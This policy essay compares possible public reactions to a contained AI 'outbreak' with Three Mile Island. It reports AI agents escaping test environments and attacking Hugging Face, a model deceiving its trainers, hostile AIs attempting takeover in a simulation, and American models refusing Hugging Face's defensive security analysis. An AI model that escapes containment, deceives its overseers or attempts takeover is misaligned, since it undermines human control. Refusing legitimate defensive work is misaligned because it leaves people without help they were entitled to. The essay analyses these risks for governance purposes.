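**An invisible and dreaded agent.** Software is as invisible as radiation, and a system trying to avoid detection should be at least as unnerving. But people also use AI, which may make it seem safer. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), a survey based on the same kind of ratings that Slovic used, found that across several technologies, people tend to see the ones they find useful as less risky. Nuclear power was useful too, but its customers only saw electricity, whereas people who use a chatbot every day see AI behaving well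 firsthand.

An AI outbreak might add a new fear without replacing people's existing ones. The University of Zurich describes three experiments, with over 10,000 people in the US and Britain, in which participants worried more about immediate problems such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity. Dramatic warnings about the future did not make them less concerned about these problems.

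**Stories that prepared the public.** There are far more stories about dangerous AI today than there were about nuclear accidents in 1979, but a contained outbreak may not resemble them. *The China Syndrome* showed an ordinary control room and a utility that lied, so the news from Pennsylvania matched it closely. A contained outbreak would look nothing like a war against robots, and people who expect *The Terminator* might decide it wasn't the danger they had been warned about. But Digital Spirits suggests that politicians took the July attack seriously partly because it was such a good science fiction story.

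**An organized opposition.** AI's opponents are better organized than Pennsylvania's anti-nuclear movement was the day before the accident. Nonprofits such as PauseAI and ControlAI already campaign for a halt, and AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports nationwide protests against data centers in July. The protesters' complaints were mostly not about AI escaping. But sites matter to protest movements, as Gorleben and Wackersdorf did to West Germany's anti-nuclear movement, and an outbreak would give people who already dislike a local data center another reason to fight it.

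They would still need a political party to take up their cause. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either major party has an advantage in handling AI. Both parties could therefore compete for worried voters or ignore them.

In 1979 the NRC was **a regulator able to act**, with the power to stop licensing new reactors nationwide. No American agency had similar powers over AI in July 2026, and none oversaw the capabilities of models used only inside companies, such as one of the two that attacked Hugging Face. The government's main technical body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart. CNAS cites proposals to raise the center's budget to between $59 million and $100 million.

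The government can still act forcefully. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models after Amazon found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, including its own staff. The controls lasted two weeks. So the government may be able to stop a model quickly, but it has no staff like the NRC's inspectors to find out what went wrong.

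### Three ways the comparison could fail

The nuclear industry had said a meltdown was extremely unlikely, whereas AI developers say AI could kill everyone. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years at more than 10 percent. An accident is less shocking if the operator predicted it, and people who already expected outbreaks have little reason to change their minds after one.

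But many people never believed the warnings. Kahn and Forlini note that critics accused the companies of using them as marketing, since a dangerous product sounds powerful. An outbreak would be news to anyone who agreed with those critics. Developers also make narrower promises, such as that a test environment is isolated, and an outbreak would break those as the accident broke Met Ed's.

Seventy-four percent of Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the September Quinnipiac University Poll. This low trust makes an outbreak less surprising, but it also makes the public harder to calm. In McGuire's theory, inoculation needs a believable refutation, and most people would not believe one from these companies.

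The second difference is that AI agents get loose fairly often, whereas no other American power plant has had a meltdown like the one in 1979. *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that security experts called an agent leaving its test environment "nothing new". By then, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had reported cases of their own. If outbreaks grow gradually, each will look only slightly worse than the last, which is how people come to see them as normal.

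Yet a run of incidents doesn't always make people react less to the next one. Digital Spirits lists several that got little political response in the nine months before the July attack, including a largely automated theft of hundreds of millions of records from nine Mexican government agencies. The July attack still drew a response. The article attributes this both to the story itself and to who told it, because OpenAI announced the attack prominently, while Anthropic had put an earlier escape by one of its models deep in a 244-page document. This explanation is a plausible guess based on a handful of cases, and it suggests that most people had missed the earlier incidents, not become bored with them.

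The third difference, probably the most important, is that after an AI attack people argue that they need more AI to protect themselves, whereas after the meltdown nobody argued that the neighbors needed a second reactor to protect them from the first. Hugging Face had to analyze the attack with a Chinese model because American models misclassified its defensive work as hacking and refused to help. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, then called for open models without restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington the same month to push for the rapid release of OpenAI's latest model, which had just taken part in the attack.

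Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that limits on access, kill switches and pauses are futile, because they mostly don't apply abroad or to models that people run on their own computers. Robert Trager of Oxford University expects governments to restrict open models, but says they would then have to help defend the people who could no longer use those models to defend themselves.

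An outbreak could still frighten people. A hospital director could buy an AI security system because they are terrified of rogue AI. Demand for more AI makes an outbreak less likely to slow development, but it doesn't support Yampolskiy's claim that people would become less worried.

### Two invented outbreaks

Suppose that two AI outbreaks each disable 300,000 computers at an average cost of $5,000, which comes to $1.5 billion. Nobody dies in either. (This counts only the damage done by the AI systems, not the cost of precautions.)

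In the first scenario, the outbreak lasts six days. On a Tuesday morning, a well-known AI company announces that an agent has copied itself out of a data center in Ohio. At noon the company says it has shut down every copy. By evening, hospitals in three states have lost the use of their computers, and 50,000 more machines fail each day. On Thursday one federal official says the copies may be able to interfere with a chemical plant, and another says they can't. The governor advises families near the plant to leave, and banks suspend transfers for the weekend. On Sunday engineers stop the spread and confirm that the copies never had access to the plant's controls.

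The second outbreak lasts ten months. Agents from a dozen companies escape at different times and disable about 1,000 computers a day. Most of the owners blame criminals or a bad software update. The following spring, a university team publishes a long report showing that AI agents were responsible. By then the companies have fixed the faults, and one of them is selling an AI product that searches for escaped agents.

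The ten-month outbreak is modeled on a more gruesome example in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025). Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients because it calculates that this would minimize costs and suffering. The hospitals give different explanations at first, including a power outage and faulty firmware. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has moved on, and the next such event worries people less. If the public could lose interest in thousands of deaths this way, it could also lose interest in $1.5 billion of broken computers.

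I expect the six-day outbreak would cause far more alarm. It has a named operator, a false reassurance and conflicting advice, and a worse disaster seems possible until Sunday. People near the plant would leave home, and reporters would have most of a week to cover the story before anyone knew how it ended.

However, the ten-month outbreak is stronger evidence of danger and should cause more worry, even though it would be less dramatic. A dozen companies repeatedly lost control and their victims couldn't tell, whereas in the six-day outbreak one company lost control once. This mismatch between drama and evidence was smaller at Three Mile Island, where the dramatic accident also revealed serious faults throughout the industry.

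Either prediction could be wrong. A war might push the six-day outbreak off the front page, or people might remember mainly that it ended on Sunday with nobody dead, as Yampolskiy would expect. The ten-month outbreak might become famous years later if somebody wrote a good book about it, as happened with Fermi 1.

### Who expects a strong reaction?

The pseudonymous physicist titotal argues in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024) that if many AI systems want to take over the world, incompetent ones will try first. The name comes from a video game player who charges into battle before his team is ready. In titotal's simplest simulation, a thousand hostile systems each estimate how many years they need to prepare. Their guesses center on the right answer, ten, with a standard deviation of two years. The most overconfident system attacks first, typically after about four years, and fails. With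 only three hostile systems, there is a decent chance that the first to attack has prepared for long enough.

The simulation assumes that the systems make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of the same model might all make the same mistake, in which case they would behave more like a single attacker. The argument is stronger if there are many different models, as titotal expects.

The simulation also can't predict how people would react. titotal relies on history for that, pointing out that the September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of airport security, and that Chernobyl held back nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll. Both events killed people, so they provide little evidence about contained accidents, and Three Mile Island would have been a better example.

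titotal does consider the inoculation hypothesis, under the name of a "false sense of security". A laughably bad first attack might persuade people that there is no threat. titotal thinks this could happen only if there were very few attacks, because people would surely notice a series in which each was stronger than the last. But that is also how normalization could happen, so the argument depends on how big the steps are. People are more likely to notice a jump from stolen test answers to a closed hospital than a dozen small steps between the two.

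CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) also expects a strong reaction, but considers it harmful. It warns that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust and leave the United States behind its competitors, and says Three Mile Island was associated with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. That figure doesn't show how much of the decline the accident caused, since American orders had collapsed before 1979. The article is more convincing on public opinion, but it discusses a large disaster, not a contained one.

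In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares do not count on warning shots. They expect that by the time AI systems make competent attempts to escape, such attempts will no longer seem new. They also expect developers to use any disaster to their advantage. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies might say that the country urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

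Like titotal, they mention September 11, but they draw a different lesson. The United States responded partly by overthrowing Iraq's government, which had almost nothing to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. In the same way, a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials were ready to propose one. On this view, a disaster can provoke a strong reaction, but the target depends on who has prepared for it.

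Elmore similarly concludes that an event can work as a warning shot only if people already know what would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognize it quickly and see what to do next. Elmore's main example of failure is an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models deceived its trainers. Safety researchers had long agreed that such behavior would be a reason to stop, but when it appeared, they argued over whether it counted.

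Elmore is probably right that people need preparation to get the policy they want, but the evidence from 1979 suggests that they can become alarmed without it. Many of the people who turned against new plants had previously been undecided, so they probably had no settled idea of what would prove nuclear power dangerous. Five days of frightening news were enough to persuade them. Preparation did affect the response, because engineers and officials already knew of weaknesses in training and inspection, and existing groups could organize a march on Washington within six weeks.

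Arguably, nobody should need a disaster to take AI seriously. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before they had seen one explode, and politicians who understood that uncontrolled AI could kill them too might treat it like a possible war. In Reuters' September poll, 55 percent of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad, even though there had been no AI catastrophe.

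### Would alarm lead to useful rules?

Public alarm alone doesn't produce a good law. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, uses the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that major policy changes happen when an undeniable problem coincides with an already developed solution and favorable politics. An outbreak could supply the problem and perhaps the politics, but not the solution.

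Congress had some proposals ready in July 2026. Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act about three weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Lieu and Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, with fines of up to $20 million a day.

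The law professor Kate Klonick thinks a kill switch solves the wrong problem. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), she argues that OpenAI described its own carelessness as proof of how powerful its models were, and that lawmakers who accept this story will write rules for unstoppable machines. She sees ordinary failures, such as disabled safeguards and a badly configured test environment. She would prefer mandatory reporting, independent audits, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to outsiders. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, likewise calls talk of machines going rogue a distraction.

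Klonick is right about the July attack. OpenAI apparently didn't know that its models were attacking anyone, so it would have had no reason to press the switch. A switch also wouldn't reach copies running on other people's computers, which is the main problem in a large outbreak. Reporting rules also depend on a company noticing the problem, so better monitoring has to come before either measure.

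But an ordinary failure and a powerful model can both help explain the same accident. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve was dangerous because it was attached to a reactor. Similarly, a badly configured test environment matters much more when the system inside can find unknown software flaws, and it will matter even more as models improve. Rules that treat AI companies as ordinary careless firms are a good start, but they may not be enough.

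The speed of the response matters too. The Kemeny Commission investigated for six months before it recommended anything, while Lieu and Moran took a day. Klonick warns that a bad rule is hard to remove once companies have adapted to it, citing website cookie notices.

Investigators of an AI outbreak might also find less to correct. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that NASA could trace the Apollo 1 fire to its probable causes, while AI companies retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare, without learning exactly what produced it. An inquiry could find the gap in a network or the manager who skipped a check, but it might not be able to explain why the model searched for the gap.

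International agreements would be even harder to reach. The Option Space notes that Three Mile Island produced no treaty, because the harm stayed inside the United States and the country could change its own rules. Chernobyl led to two treaties within months, because its fallout crossed borders and the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to bring both sides of the Cold War together. A large AI outbreak could cross borders in minutes, but no agency for AI has that kind of standing.

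The accident did help other countries later. INPO, which American utilities had set up in 1979, became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators after Chernobyl. A contained AI outbreak might likewise lead to an inspection system that other countries could copy after a worse outbreak.

Low public attention is the other limit. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), most people favor strong regulation of AI but rank it low among their concerns, and elites and institutions have more influence over policy when the public isn't paying attention. Safety can still improve under those conditions. NRC staff and utility executives were responsible for much of the improvement after 1979, including simulator tests that few voters thought about. But the utilities cooperated partly because they feared the NRC would use its power to close their plants. AI companies would have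 less reason to police each other unless an outbreak also gave somebody similar power over them.
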